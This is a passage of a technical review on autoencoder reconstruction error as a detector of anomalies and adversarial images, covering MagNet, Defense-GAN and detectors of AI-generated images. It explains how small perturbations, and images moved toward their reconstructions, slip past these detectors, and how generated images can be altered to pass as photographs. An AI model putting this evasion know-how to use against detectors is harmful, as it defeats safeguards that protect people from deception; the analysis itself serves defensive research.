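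The CMS Collaboration (2025) found the same in particle physics. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, it trained an autoencoder on simulated jets (sprays of particles) from top-quark events, using eight numbers to describe each jet. The collaboration wanted the error to pick out jets containing hypothetical dark-matter particles, but the AUC was close to 0.5. Shortening the code from six numbers to five, four, three or two made no real difference. The AUC rose early in training, then fell as the autoencoder got better at reconstructing ordinary jets, so a lower loss on clean data can come with worse detection.

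Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, offer another explanation. Their autoencoder, trained on all ten MNIST digits, reproduced blank images and fragments of digits but failed on a picture of a shirt, so it was not copying every input. They suggest it learned to rebuild the parts of an image without learning which combinations are valid. When they erased the top or bottom half of digits, reconstruction error distinguished them from whole digits with an AUC of only 0.52.

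Code length still matters in their experiments. When they trained on every digit except 9 and used 9s as the anomalies, the AUC was 0.63 with a code of two numbers, 0.83 with eight, and 0.53 with 32. They suspect that long codes make it easier to recombine parts. A designer who has only clean images cannot measure these AUCs and so does not know which length to choose.

Visually simple images can also have low reconstruction error even when they are unlike the training data. Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on photographs of house numbers and on plain grey images. The AUCs for detecting these unfamiliar images by their error were 0.175 and 0.006, so they usually had smaller errors than the familiar ones. Yamaç and colleagues saw a similar reversal in a variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a probability distribution over codes.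 Its mean squared error was almost nine times as high on sharp images as on images with strong motion blur.

### Proposed repairs and their costs

The normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues makes the energy interpretation true by construction. It assigns each input the probability density

p(x) = exp(−E(x)² / T) / Ω,

where T is a constant and Ω makes the total probability equal 1. Because the total is fixed, low errors in one region reduce the probability everywhere else, so the network cannot fit the clean data well while also reconstructing many other inputs. Each training step lowers the error on clean images and raises it on samples from p. A random walk that drifts towards lower errors supplies the samples. If the network reconstructs some foreign image well, the walk should eventually find it, and training then raises its error.

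When Yoon and colleagues held out each MNIST digit in turn as the anomaly, their method's average AUC was 0.955, compared with 0.677 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.839 for a variational one. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the AUC rose from 0.175 to 0.920. But the gain depended on starting the walks from images that the decoder had produced. With two standard ways of starting them, the MNIST average was only 0.68. Training is also slow, because each sample takes dozens of steps. Fifty epochs on MNIST take about eight hours on one GPU, at ten minutes each, on top of the ordinary training beforehand. Checking an input afterwards takes no more computation than before.

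The CMS Collaboration found this training unstable on its jet data. Once the error on clean data had stopped falling, training kept lowering the loss by raising the error on the samples without limit. A modified loss prevented that, but after long training the AUC fell again while the loss looked normal. The collaboration therefore trained the network to minimise the Wasserstein distance between its samples and the clean data, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. This made training stable and detection at least as good, but training could take up to ten times longer. The tests used inputs of eight numbers, far fewer than in an image.

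Memory modules, which Gong and colleagues introduced in 2019, store patterns from the clean data and make the autoencoder rely on them to reconstruct inputs. This limits what it can reproduce, but Bouman and Heskes note that it also severely reduces reconstruction quality and complicates training. The residual on clean data grows, which seriously hinders the detection of small changes. Yoon and colleagues could not obtain the training code, so they tested a related design that allows only a finite list of codes. Its average AUC on held-out digits was 0.736, modestly better than the ordinary autoencoder's.

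Other designs also check whether the code itself is unusual, by measuring its distance from the codes of clean data or the density of those codes around it. But the encoder maps many different images to the same code, so an anomaly can have an ordinary code. Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that these checks do not always work. One density-based method, by Zong and colleagues (2018), averaged 0.423 on the held-out digits, which is worse than guessing.

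Designers can also train against artificial anomalies. Bauer pasted foreign textures onto clean images and reported an AUC of 0.999 on a benchmark of factory products with defects, compared with 0.630 for an ordinary autoencoder. The networks also differed, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. Yamaç and colleagues perturb clean images and train the network both to restore the original and to keep its output at least a set distance from the perturbed version. This training, a second autoencoder that processes the codes, and some smaller changes together raised the AUC for 4s, 5s and 7s from 0.866 to 0.929. Their guarantee covers only the kinds of perturbation used in training, so the designer again has to guess what anomalies will look like.

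### Large errors close to the data

The true distance from the manifold cannot change by more than the input moves. If m is the point of M nearest to x, then x + δ is at most ‖x − m‖ + ‖δ‖ away from m. The same argument works in the other direction, so

|d(x + δ) − d(x)| ≤ ‖δ‖.

The reconstruction error has a weaker limit because the output r(x) moves as well:

|E(x + δ) − E(x)| ≤ (1 + L) · ‖δ‖,

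where L is the Lipschitz constant of r, as in the two-sided bound. L can be very large. In the two-cluster example with σ = 0.1, moving from 0 to 0.02 brings the input slightly closer to clean data but raises the error from 0 to 0.94. Training with random noise discourages such strong responses near the data on average, but an attacker needs only one direction in which the network is sensitive.

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) found such directions in detectors of AI-generated images (*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*). Generators such as Stable Diffusion and Flux first produce a code, which an autoencoder's decoder turns into an image. That autoencoder usually reconstructs the generator's images more accurately than photographs, so a low error suggests an image is generated. Generated images take the place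 of clean data here, and someone who wants to pass one off as a photograph has to raise its error.

They tested three detectors, all of which measure the error with LPIPS, a score of how different two images look, computed from a neural network's responses to them:

- AEROBLADE uses the error directly.
- HFI subtracts the error of a slightly blurred copy, which isolates the contribution of fine detail.
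- RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy, because rotation makes generated images harder to reconstruct but has little effect on photographs.

The test set had 300 images generated by Midjourney, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and 100 photographs, all at 512 by 512 pixels. The attack altered only the generated images, using 20 gradient steps and changing no colour value by more than ε. One version pushed the altered image's code as far as possible from the original image's code. The other directly maximised the LPIPS difference between the altered image and its reconstruction. Neither version used the detectors.

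At ε = 3/255 or 4/255, the AUC generally fell to 0.5 or below for all three detectors and all three generators. A change of 3/255 is three brightness levels out of 256. Over the whole image, its L2 length is at most 10.4, about 1% of the distance between an all-black and an all-white image, so the image's true L2 distance from any set of images cannot have changed by more than 10.4. The comparison is loose because the detectors measure error in LPIPS rather than L2. When Demchenko and colleagues made the attack maximise mean squared error instead, it was considerably weaker but still worked in most configurations.

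At 3/255, the attack on the code and the attack on the error both scored about 0.96 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. In LPIPS, the altered images differed from the originals by 0.24 for the first attack and 0.38 for the second. Demchenko and colleagues consider the first attack's changes reasonably imperceptible and the second's more apparent, although the second was more effective against the detectors.

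An attacker does not need to know which autoencoder the detector uses, because images altered against one autoencoder also fooled detectors that used another. Light JPEG compression weakened the attack slightly, but stronger compression did not protect the detectors. The same sensitivity could cause false alarms in a detector that rejects images with a large error as adversarial, since someone could slightly alter a harmless image to raise its error.

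The full version of RDD also tests how well the generator's diffusion model can reproduce the image's code. On 100 Midjourney images, this score identified the altered images better as the perturbation grew, and adding it reduced the effect of the attack on the code. It helped much less against the attack that targeted the reconstruction error directly.

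## The error as a detector, and how it performs as perturbations shrink

In MagNet, Meng and Chen set the threshold on the reconstruction error using only clean images, so the detector does not depend on any particular attack. It can catch every adversarial image when the perturbations are large, but in several tests with small perturbations, it rejected adversarial images about as often as clean ones.

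### How MagNet sets its threshold

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on clean images to minimise the mean squared error. Meng and Chen used 55,000 MNIST digits and 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.
2. Compute E(x) for 5,000 clean validation images that were not in the training set.
3. Choose an acceptable false positive rate, and find the lowest threshold that keeps the rate on the validation images within it.
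4. Reject any later input whose error exceeds the threshold.

(They write that they choose the "highest" threshold that meets the limit, but any higher one would meet it too, and they also want it as low as possible.)

The threshold for each MNIST detector allows a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the threshold for the CIFAR-10 detector allows 0.5%. With 5,000 validation images, each detector can reject at most five digits or 25 photographs. The threshold therefore depends on the few clean images that the autoencoder reconstructs worst. A threshold set by only five digits is also imprecise, and could easily reject two or ten of the next 5,000.

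The autoencoders are small, but most have no bottleneck. One of the two MNIST networks encodes each 784-pixel image as a 14 by 14 grid with three numbers at each point, or 588 numbers in total. The other MNIST network and the CIFAR-10 network keep three numbers for every pixel, so their codes are at least as long as the input. The CIFAR-10 network is a denoising autoencoder, trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.025, which moves each image by about 1.4 in L2 distance.

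The norm affects which errors stand out. Suppose one reconstruction is off by 0.01 at all 784 pixels of a digit, and another is off by 1 at a single pixel. The first has an L1 error of 7.84 and an L2 error of 0.28, while the second has an error of 1 under both norms. A threshold on the L1 error is therefore better at catching faint errors spread over the whole image, and one on the L2 error is better at catching a few large ones. Meng and Chen used one detector of each kind on MNIST and found that they were enough to cover both cases. A digit has to pass both, so together they may reject up to 0.2% of clean digits. On CIFAR-10 they used only the L1 error.

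Some earlier detectors, such as that of Metzen and colleagues (2017), had to be trained on adversarial images to tell them from clean ones. According to Meng and Chen, that detector rejected many clean images if its training examples had slight perturbations, and it missed slight perturbations if its training examples had strong ones. A detector based on reconstruction error doesn't require choosing a perturbation strength for training, but setting its threshold involves the same trade-off between rejecting clean images and missing slight perturbations. The defender can estimate the false positive rate from clean images alone, but the true positive rate depends on the attack and can't be known without testing one.

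Meng and Chen acknowledge that the detector "becomes less effective on adversarial examples whose reconstruction errors are small". They saw this when they ran the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on CIFAR-10 with confidence settings κ from 0 to 100, simulating an oblivious attacker. At high κ, where the perturbations are larger, the detectors rejected most of the images. At low κ, MagNet relied on its reformer, an autoencoder whose output replaces the input before classification. At intermediate κ, the reformer was losing its effect and the detectors were not yet rejecting many images. Meng and Chen call this range a window of opportunity for the attacker.

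These experiments do not isolate the reconstruction error. On CIFAR-10, MagNet also used two detectors based on the classifier's outputs. Its accuracy figures count an adversarial image as a success if MagNet rejects it or classifies it correctly, so they do not show how many images MagNet detected by their reconstruction error.

### Searching a generator's outputs instead

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, measure the error without an encoder. They use a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator G turns a short random code z into an image, and a second network tries to tell generated images from real ones. After training on clean images, G should produce images that resemble them. For an input x, the defender searches for the code whose image is the closest match and rejects x if

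min ‖G(z) − x‖₂² > θ, over all codes z,

where θ is the threshold. The search starts from several random codes, improves each by gradient descent, and keeps the best result.

This error has a simpler relation to distance than an autoencoder's. If the search finds the best match, the error equals the distance from x to the nearest output G can produce, with no distortion from an encoder and decoder. It can still differ from the distance to the real manifold because G's outputs don't match that manifold exactly or because the search stops too early.

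The second problem can be serious. Samangouei and colleagues replaced clean MNIST digits with the closest matches a search could find, then classified the matches. With 100 gradient steps, the classifier was right 70% of the time when the search had one starting point, 98% with ten and over 99% with 20. A search with a single start therefore often ends at a poor match, which gives a clean digit a large error. The number of starts also strongly affected the detector's true and false positive rates. The longest searches they timed took about 0.8 seconds per image, whereas an autoencoder needs only one pass.

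Searching for longer can also help the attacker. On digits altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with ε = 0.3, the classifier's accuracy was 93% after 400 steps but 91% after 1,600. Samangouei and colleagues attribute the drop to the long search beginning to reproduce some of the adversarial noise. They still found that detection worked best with many steps and many starts.

They tested detection on the MNIST test set and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same 28-by-28 format. The attacker knew neither the classifier's parameters nor the defence, and so knew less than the attacker in Meng and Chen's tests. The attacker trained a substitute classifier on 150 real images and additional synthetic ones, using labels obtained by querying the real classifier, and then ran FGSM on the substitute.

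Detection was effective at ε = 0.3, but this is a very large perturbation. It changes pixels by up to 77 of 255 brightness levels, and Samangouei and colleagues note that it makes Fashion-MNIST images hard even for people to classify. When they made ε very small, attacks became hard to detect at low false positive rates. An exact search over a generator's outputs therefore does not remove the weakness that Meng and Chen described. The curves include every altered test image, whether or not it fooled the classifier.

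### Detection rates for smaller perturbations

In *Nowhere to Hide*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) examined reconstruction error alone on CIFAR-10. They trained a small autoencoder on clean photographs and plotted its mean squared error for 100 clean images and for successful adversarial versions of them. The attacker had full access to the classifier but did not know about the detector.

One attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), a version of the iterative gradient method that starts from a random point near the original. At ε = 0.1, or about 26 brightness levels, every PGD image had a larger error than every clean one, so a threshold on the error could separate them. No threshold could do this for the other attack, Carlini-Wagner L2 with κ = 1.5, because its images had errors in the same range as the clean ones.

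The PGD perturbations had an average L2 length of 3.8, while the Carlini-Wagner perturbations averaged only 0.16. For comparison, the average squared error on clean images corresponds to a reconstruction error of about 1.25. Raising κ from 0 to 1.5 did not lengthen the Carlini-Wagner perturbations in this test, but Meng and Chen used much larger values, up to 100.

Liu and colleagues partly fill the wide gap between these two attacks with detection rates for MagNet, which they compare with other detectors. They do not state the dataset or the units of the perturbation size ε, but the dataset appears to be CIFAR-10 and ε appears to be in brightness levels out of 255. MagNet caught 3% of the adversarial images made with FGSM at ε = 16 and 100% at ε = 32.

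Below that jump, the detection rates in the table are close to the false positive rate. The detectors NSS and LID learn from adversarial examples as well as clean ones. Feature squeezing simplifies an image, for example by smoothing it, and checks how much the classifier's prediction changes.

| Detector | False positive rate | FGSM, ε = 8 | FGSM, ε = 16 | PGD, ε = 8 | PGD, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
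| MagNet | 0.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Feature squeezing | 5.1% | 29.3% | 35.3% | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| LID | 0.3–3.8% | 53.0% | 81.2% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| NSS | 6.6% | 87.6% | 99.9% | 57.1% | 93.2% |

A detector that rejected 0.8% of images at random would do about as well as MagNet in three of the four columns. Some of the difference arises because MagNet's threshold is stricter than most of the others. But a looser threshold helps only if adversarial images tend to have larger errors than clean ones.

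LID and NSS also get worse when ε falls from 16 to 8, but they remain far better than guessing. Perturbations of this size therefore still leave detectable traces, though MagNet misses almost all of them. Part of the advantage of LID and NSS comes from training on adversarial examples, and Liu and colleagues warn that such detectors may do poorly on new kinds of attack. Feature squeezing does not need adversarial examples and, unlike LID and NSS, does worse against PGD as the perturbation grows.

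The MagNet results may not come from the reconstruction error alone. MagNet caught 57% of the images altered by DeepFool, which normally makes very small perturbations. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, DeepFool's perturbations had an average length of 0.23, whereas an FGSM perturbation at ε = 16 can be as long as 3.5. A detector using only the error should not catch most of the DeepFool images and miss nearly all of the FGSM images. Either the DeepFool perturbations in the comparison were much larger, or MagNet also used the classifier's outputs. Liu and colleagues do not say which of MagNet's detectors they included.

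The two sets of results also show that no single perturbation size marks the point where detection starts to work. Liu and colleagues' own autoencoder perfectly separated PGD images whose perturbations averaged 3.8, not much longer than those of the FGSM images that MagNet missed. The autoencoder, the attack and the threshold all affect the outcome. A plot with only 100 clean images can't show how a detector performs at a false positive rate below 1%.

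### A 2026 retest

In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) used MagNet as a baseline for their own detector. They measured the L1 reconstruction error and set the threshold for a false positive rate of 15%, far looser than Meng and Chen's. The attacks targeted the classifier, a standard network called ResNet-18, and did not account for MagNet. Most used the classifier's gradients, except Square, which only queries the classifier and searches for a perturbation at random. Auto-PGD adjusts PGD's step size automatically, and AutoAttack combines four attacks, including Auto-PGD and Square.

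The table gives the share of adversarial CIFAR-10 images that MagNet rejected.

| Attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 74% | 84% |
| Auto-PGD | 73% | 85% |
| FGSM | 15% | 15% |
| Square | 15% | 15% |

MagNet probably did worse than guessing on FGSM and Square, because it seems to have rejected about 26% of clean test images, not the stated 15%, and only about 15% of the images altered by these attacks. Kaul and colleagues report that, for FGSM at the smaller ε, MagNet correctly judged whether an image was clean or adversarial 44.7% of the time. If half the images were clean, this is the average of the 15.3% of adversarial images that it caught and the share of clean images that it accepted, which must then be 74%. The same calculation gives 74% for the other attacks.

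A likely reason for the gap is that Kaul and colleagues set the threshold on training images, which an autoencoder often reconstructs better than new ones. Meng and Chen guard against this by setting theirs on a separate validation set.

The much better results for AutoAttack and Auto-PGD than for FGSM are hard to attribute to the reconstruction error. FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full ε, so its perturbations should be at least as long as those of any attack with the same limit. If the detector measured only the error, FGSM images should not be so much harder to catch. Kaul and colleagues describe MagNet as also comparing the classifier's outputs for an image and its reconstruction, and this second score may be responsible for many of the detections.

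Some of their figures for MagNet are also inconsistent. For Square on CIFAR-10, the overall accuracy is 44.4% in one table and 91.9% in another. For PGD, they report an AUC of 0.51 but detection rates of 78% and 88%. A detector that catches 78% of adversarial images while rejecting 26% of clean ones must have an AUC of at least 0.58. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore weak evidence about how the error responds to perturbation size.

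Their results on Fashion-MNIST are more consistent. MagNet's accuracy was between 49% and 51% for AutoAttack, Auto-PGD, PGD, FGSM and Square, at both 4/255 and 8/255. Half of the test set is clean, so guessing would score 50%. They also tested a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools the classifier when added to many different images. MagNet's accuracy against it was 50.2% at ε = 4/255, 50.7% at 8/255 and 51.8% at 12/255, a rise within the variation between their runs. The largest of these perturbations, 12/255, is about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a sixth of the ε = 0.3 at which Defense-GAN detected attacks on the same dataset.

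Larger changes were easy to detect there. When the attack replaced a 7-by-7-pixel square with a conspicuous pattern, MagNet's accuracy rose to 90%. But on the photographs in CIFAR-10, MagNet caught only 28% of images with a visible 8-by-8-pixel patch, barely more than the 26% of clean images it rejected.

Each of these rates covers a single attack, which favours the detector. Even an attacker who knows nothing about the detector can try several standard attacks and use one that it misses. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, use a stricter test. They alter each clean image with several attack methods and objectives under the same size limit, and discard the versions that do not fool the classifier. The detector succeeds on that image only if it catches all the remaining versions. If a detector catches 84% of AutoAttack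 images and 15% of FGSM images, as MagNet did at ε = 8/255, and both attacks fool the classifier on every image, its score on this test cannot exceed 15%.

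## Why the signal disappears near clean data

A perturbation δ changes an input's true distance from the manifold by at most ‖δ‖, so a small perturbation adds little distance to detect. The reconstruction error can change by up to (1 + L) · ‖δ‖, where L is the autoencoder's Lipschitz constant, but it usually changes by much less than ‖δ‖. This is because the autoencoder copies part of the perturbation into its output, and the rest adds little to the error that the clean input already had.

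If a residual measures squared distance from a manifold, its size alone cannot reliably distinguish normal data from other inputs close enough to the manifold, no matter how an attacker finds the perturbation. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) reach the same conclusion for falsified measurements in power grids.

### The part that the autoencoder fails to copy

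Let e(x) = x − r(x) be the residual, a list with one difference for each pixel value. The reconstruction error E(x) is its length. How the residual responds to a perturbation depends on how the output r(x) responds, which the Jacobian of r describes. The Jacobian J is a matrix with n rows and n columns. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in output value i per unit change in input value j. For a small perturbation,

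r(x + δ) ≈ r(x) + Jδ.

Subtracting both sides from x + δ gives

e(x + δ) ≈ e(x) + (I − J)δ,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged. Jδ is the part of the perturbation that the autoencoder copies. The rest, u = (I − J)δ, is the uncopied part, and only u changes the residual.

The autoencoder that projects onto the line y = x replaces both coordinates with their average, so every entry of J is ½. Three perturbations show what happens:

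- δ = (0.2, 0.2) runs along the line. The autoencoder copies all of it, so u = 0 and the error does not change.
- δ = (0.2, −0.2) is normal to the line. The autoencoder copies none of it, so u = δ, with a length of 0.28.
- δ = (0.2, 0) is diagonal to the line. The autoencoder copies (0.1, 0.1), so u = (0.1, −0.1). Its length is 0.14, compared with 0.2 for δ.

With an orthogonal projection like this one, u is never longer than δ, but with other autoencoders it can be. For example, the map (x, y) → (x, x) also reproduces the line perfectly, but it turns δ = (0.2, −0.2) into u = (0, −0.4), which is 1.4 times as long as δ.

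For denoising autoencoders, Alain and Bengio derived J as well as r. For small training noise σ,

J ≈ I + σ² · H,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density, which describes how sharply the log-density curves in each direction. The uncopied part is therefore about −σ²Hδ. Across the manifold the log-density curves sharply, so the autoencoder copies little of the perturbation. Along the manifold it is nearly flat, and the autoencoder copies almost everything. The clean residual, about σ² times the score, is zero only where the density is locally flat, such as at a peak, so even an ideal denoising autoencoder leaves a residual on most clean images.

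This approximation assumes that J hardly changes between x and x + δ. It fails where J changes quickly, as it does midway between two clusters. There, a tiny step can produce a large jump in the error.

### Why the error rises so slowly

Squaring the length of the new residual gives

E(x + δ)² ≈ E(x)² + 2 e(x)·u + ‖u‖².

The middle term is the cross term. The dot product e(x)·u multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It equals E(x) · ‖u‖ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the clean residual and the uncopied part. If the two are unrelated, the positive and negative products nearly cancel. In a space of n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.036 for MNIST. Ignoring the cross term leaves

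E(x + δ) ≈ √(E(x)² + ‖u‖²) ≈ E(x) + ‖u‖² / (2E(x)),

where the last step requires u to be short compared with the clean residual.

The squares of the two lengths therefore add, as for the sides of a right-angled triangle. If the clean error is 2, an uncopied part of length 1 raises it by 0.24, one of length 0.5 by 0.06, and one of length 0.1 by 0.0025. Halving the perturbation cuts the rise to about a quarter. If the autoencoder had no clean residual, the error would equal the full length of u and this problem would not arise.

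The formula applies to the L2 error, but the L1 error has a similar weakness. Suppose the clean residual is +0.03 at half the pixels and −0.03 at the other half. The attack adds 0.01 to every pixel, and the autoencoder copies none of that change into its output. The absolute errors become 0.04 and 0.02, so their average is still 0.03. If the attack adds 0.05, the errors become 0.08 and 0.02, and the average rises to 0.05. In this example, the average rises only when the perturbation is larger than the clean residual of 0.03.

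### When the cross term matters

The cross term shrinks in proportion to the perturbation, but ‖u‖² shrinks in proportion to its square. For small perturbations, even a weak relation between u and the clean residual can therefore decide whether the error rises or falls. The error falls whenever

cos θ < −‖u‖ / (2E(x)).

With a clean error of 2 and an uncopied part u of length 0.3, the limit is −0.075. If the direction of u were random among the 784 dimensions of MNIST, the attack would lower the error for about 2% of images.

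The direction may not be random, for at least three reasons:

- An autoencoder that blurs its input leaves edges and fine texture in the residual. An attack that strengthens those edges makes the cross term positive, and one that weakens them makes it negative.
- Many autoencoders, including MagNet's, end in sigmoid units, which cannot output exactly 0. The residual on the black background of a digit is therefore slightly negative. An attacker can only brighten those pixels, since their values cannot go below 0, and a slight brightening brings them closer to the reconstruction.
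- An attacker who knows the autoencoder can choose the direction deliberately. Moving the image straight towards its reconstruction makes cos θ equal to −1 if the autoencoder copies none of the change, and the error then falls by the full length of the perturbation. An attacker who wants a false alarm can move the image the opposite way.

### A worked example

We can turn a rise in the error into a detection rate by assuming that errors follow a normal distribution. The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose that clean images have errors with a mean of μ = 2.0 and a standard deviation of s = 0.5, and that the autoencoder copies none of the perturbation. An attack of length ‖δ‖ then raises the mean error to

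μ′ = √(μ² + ‖δ‖²).

If the spread stays the same, the AUC is

AUC = Φ((μ′ − μ) / (s√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The √2 appears because the AUC compares two random images, each with its own spread. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is μ + 2.326s = 3.16, and the true positive rate is

TPR = Φ((μ′ − μ)/s − 2.326).

| Length of the perturbation | Mean error after the attack | AUC | Detected at a 1% false positive rate |
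|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.02 | 0.51 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.24 | 0.63 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 2.83 | 0.88 | 25% |
| 4 | 4.47 | 1.00 | 99.6% |

For perturbations of length 0.3, the detector does barely better than rejecting 1% of images at random. When the perturbation is as long as the average clean error, the AUC looks respectable, but three quarters of the adversarial images still pass. The detection rate then rises steeply, which resembles MagNet's jump from 3% to 100% detection when the size of an FGSM attack doubled.

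A perturbation raises the error most on images whose clean error is small, which are the furthest below the threshold. The formulas simplify this by adding the same amount to every image's error. Adding the squares separately for each image gives an AUC of 0.92 and a detection rate of 18% for a perturbation of length 2, and does not change the results for a length of 0.3.

The spread of the clean errors matters more than their mean. Suppose the clean residual were random noise, equally strong in all 784 pixels of every digit, with the same mean error of 2.0. Fluctuations in so many pixels nearly cancel, so the standard deviation would be only about 0.05. The detector would then catch about 98% of perturbations of length 1, instead of 3%.

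Reconstruction errors on real clean data vary much more than this because some images are harder to reconstruct than others. An 8 has more strokes than a 1, and a sharp photograph has more detail than a blurred one. Network traffic has the same problem. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) notes that poor reconstruction of some header fields raises the total error on harmless packets.

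Liu, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *DAFAR*, saw the effect of this spread in a detector that reconstructs images from a classifier's internal features. On CIFAR-10, the errors of clean and weakly perturbed images were not clearly separate. They write that one solution would be to train the detector until the range of clean scores shrinks to zero, but they consider this very difficult.

### Published errors and perturbation sizes

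Published measurements suggest that the invented figures are realistic for MNIST and too favourable for CIFAR-10. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) report an average clean error of 2.1 for an MNIST autoencoder with a code of 16 numbers, and 7.88 for a CIFAR-10 autoencoder. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) report that their L2 attack had to move an image by an average of 1.64 on MNIST and 0.30 on CIFAR-10 to make an undefended classifier choose a randomly selected wrong class.

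The table combines these figures with the autoencoder and perturbations from *Nowhere to Hide*, by Liu and colleagues. The last two columns are predictions, calculated by adding squares and assuming that the autoencoder copies none of the perturbation.

| Autoencoder | Attack | Clean error | Length of the perturbation | Predicted error | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir and colleagues, MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 2.1 | 1.64 | 2.66 | 27% |
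| Shamir and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 7.88 | 0.30 | 7.886 | 0.07% |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 1.25 | 0.16 | 1.26 | 0.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | 1.25 | 3.8 | 4.00 | 220% |

The first two rows pair an autoencoder from one paper with an attack from another, so they show only the rough scale. The last two rows come from a single experiment, in which reconstruction error separated only the PGD images from clean ones, as predicted.

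The two CIFAR-10 autoencoders have very different clean errors, but the Carlini-Wagner perturbations are much smaller than either. The number of pixel values explains part of the difference between the datasets. If autoencoders are equally accurate per value on both datasets, clean error grows with the square root of the number of values, so it would be about twice as large on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST. The perturbation an attacker needs does not have to grow with the number of values, and here it was less than a fifth as long on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST.

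*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports MagNet's window of opportunity on MNIST as well, where Meng and Chen had not seen one. The copy of MagNet trained for that paper performed worst when κ was between 10 and 20. At κ = 15, successful Carlini-Wagner perturbations had an average length of 1.48, which is shorter than the clean error of 2.1 in the table. MagNet's own clean error is probably lower than 2.1, though, because its autoencoders compress digits much less.

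### The bottleneck trade-off

A longer code can reduce the clean residual, but it may also let the autoencoder copy more of the perturbation. Another invented example shows both effects. Suppose clean images typically differ from the average image by a length of 6 in coarse features, 2 in medium ones and 0.5 in fine ones. An attack of length 1 has parts of length 0.2, 0.6 and 0.77 in the same three groups.

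| What the autoencoder copies | Clean error | Uncopied part of the attack | Error after the attack | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse features only | 2.06 | 0.98 | 2.28 | 11% |
| Coarse and medium features | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 84% |
| 95% of everything | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 1% |

The autoencoder with the tightest bottleneck reproduces almost none of the perturbation, but its large residual on clean images hides the resulting error. The loosest autoencoder has the smallest clean residual and the weakest signal. Its error is 5% of the image's distance from the average image, so it contains no information about the manifold.

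Researchers who use autoencoders to find other kinds of anomaly have measured this trade-off:

- *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards* (2021) tested autoencoders on three sets of images for robots. Longer codes lowered the error on both normal and anomalous images, and an intermediate length of 16 numbers separated the two best in all three sets.
- *Anomaly Detection in Automated Fibre Placement* (2023) looked for defects in a process that builds parts from strips of composite material. With 128 numbers, the autoencoder reconstructed normal and defective samples well. With 16, it still reconstructed normal samples fairly well, but did worse on the defects.
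- *Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics* (2025) compared codes of 4, 8 and 12 numbers on particle collisions, with five training runs for each. Longer codes lowered the training loss, but the ordinary autoencoder generally became worse at detection and varied more from run to run. A network of spiking units, which communicate in pulses, did not get worse.

An autoencoder with a long code can still fail to copy its input exactly. In *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (2024), the errors on chest X-rays stopped falling once the code had more than 512 numbers. Even then, normal images had smaller errors than abnormal ones, which the paper attributes to the network's limited capacity. Detection still suffered when the code was too long or too short, and brain scans needed longer codes than X-rays.

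The anomalies in these studies, such as defects and disease, are usually much larger than an adversarial perturbation, so the code lengths that detect them best may not be best for detecting attacks. The best length for detecting an attack depends on which features the attack changes. In the example, all three autoencoders would miss an attack that changes only coarse features.

MagNet's autoencoder for CIFAR-10 is only loosely constrained. Its code is as long as the image, and Meng and Chen used three layers of 3-by-3 filters with no downsampling, so each output pixel depends only on a 7-by-7 patch of the input. The network can smooth a patch, but it cannot detect whether the patches together form a plausible bird or cat.

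This network is trained with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.025, which discourages it from simply copying its input. By the earlier formula for the gain, an ideal denoiser leaves a share σ²/(v + σ²) of a perturbation uncopied in a direction where clean data have variance v. That share is 50% where clean photographs have a standard deviation of 0.025, 20% where it is 0.05, and 6% where it is 0.1. The error depends on the square of the uncopied part, so a share of 20% raises the error by only about 4% as much as if none of the perturbation were copied.

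This may explain why MagNet missed most FGSM images with perturbations of length up to 3.5, although the autoencoder in *Nowhere to Hide* separated PGD images with only slightly longer perturbations from clean ones. Meng and Chen do not report how much of a perturbation their network copies, so the explanation is untested. More training noise would make the network copy less, but it would also raise the clean residual. In a direction where clean images vary by 0.05, an ideal denoiser for noise with σ = 0.1 removes 80% of both the perturbation and the clean images' own variation.

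Heavy copying may not hurt MagNet as a whole, since its reformer needs accurate reconstructions. Lu and colleagues widened its MNIST autoencoders from 3 filters per layer to 256, so one of them encodes a 784-pixel digit as 50,176 numbers. The classifier's accuracy on clean digits that passed through MagNet rose from 99.13% to 99.24%. They found that changes of this kind could strengthen MagNet, but an attack that minimises a mix of L1 and L2 length still got past it.

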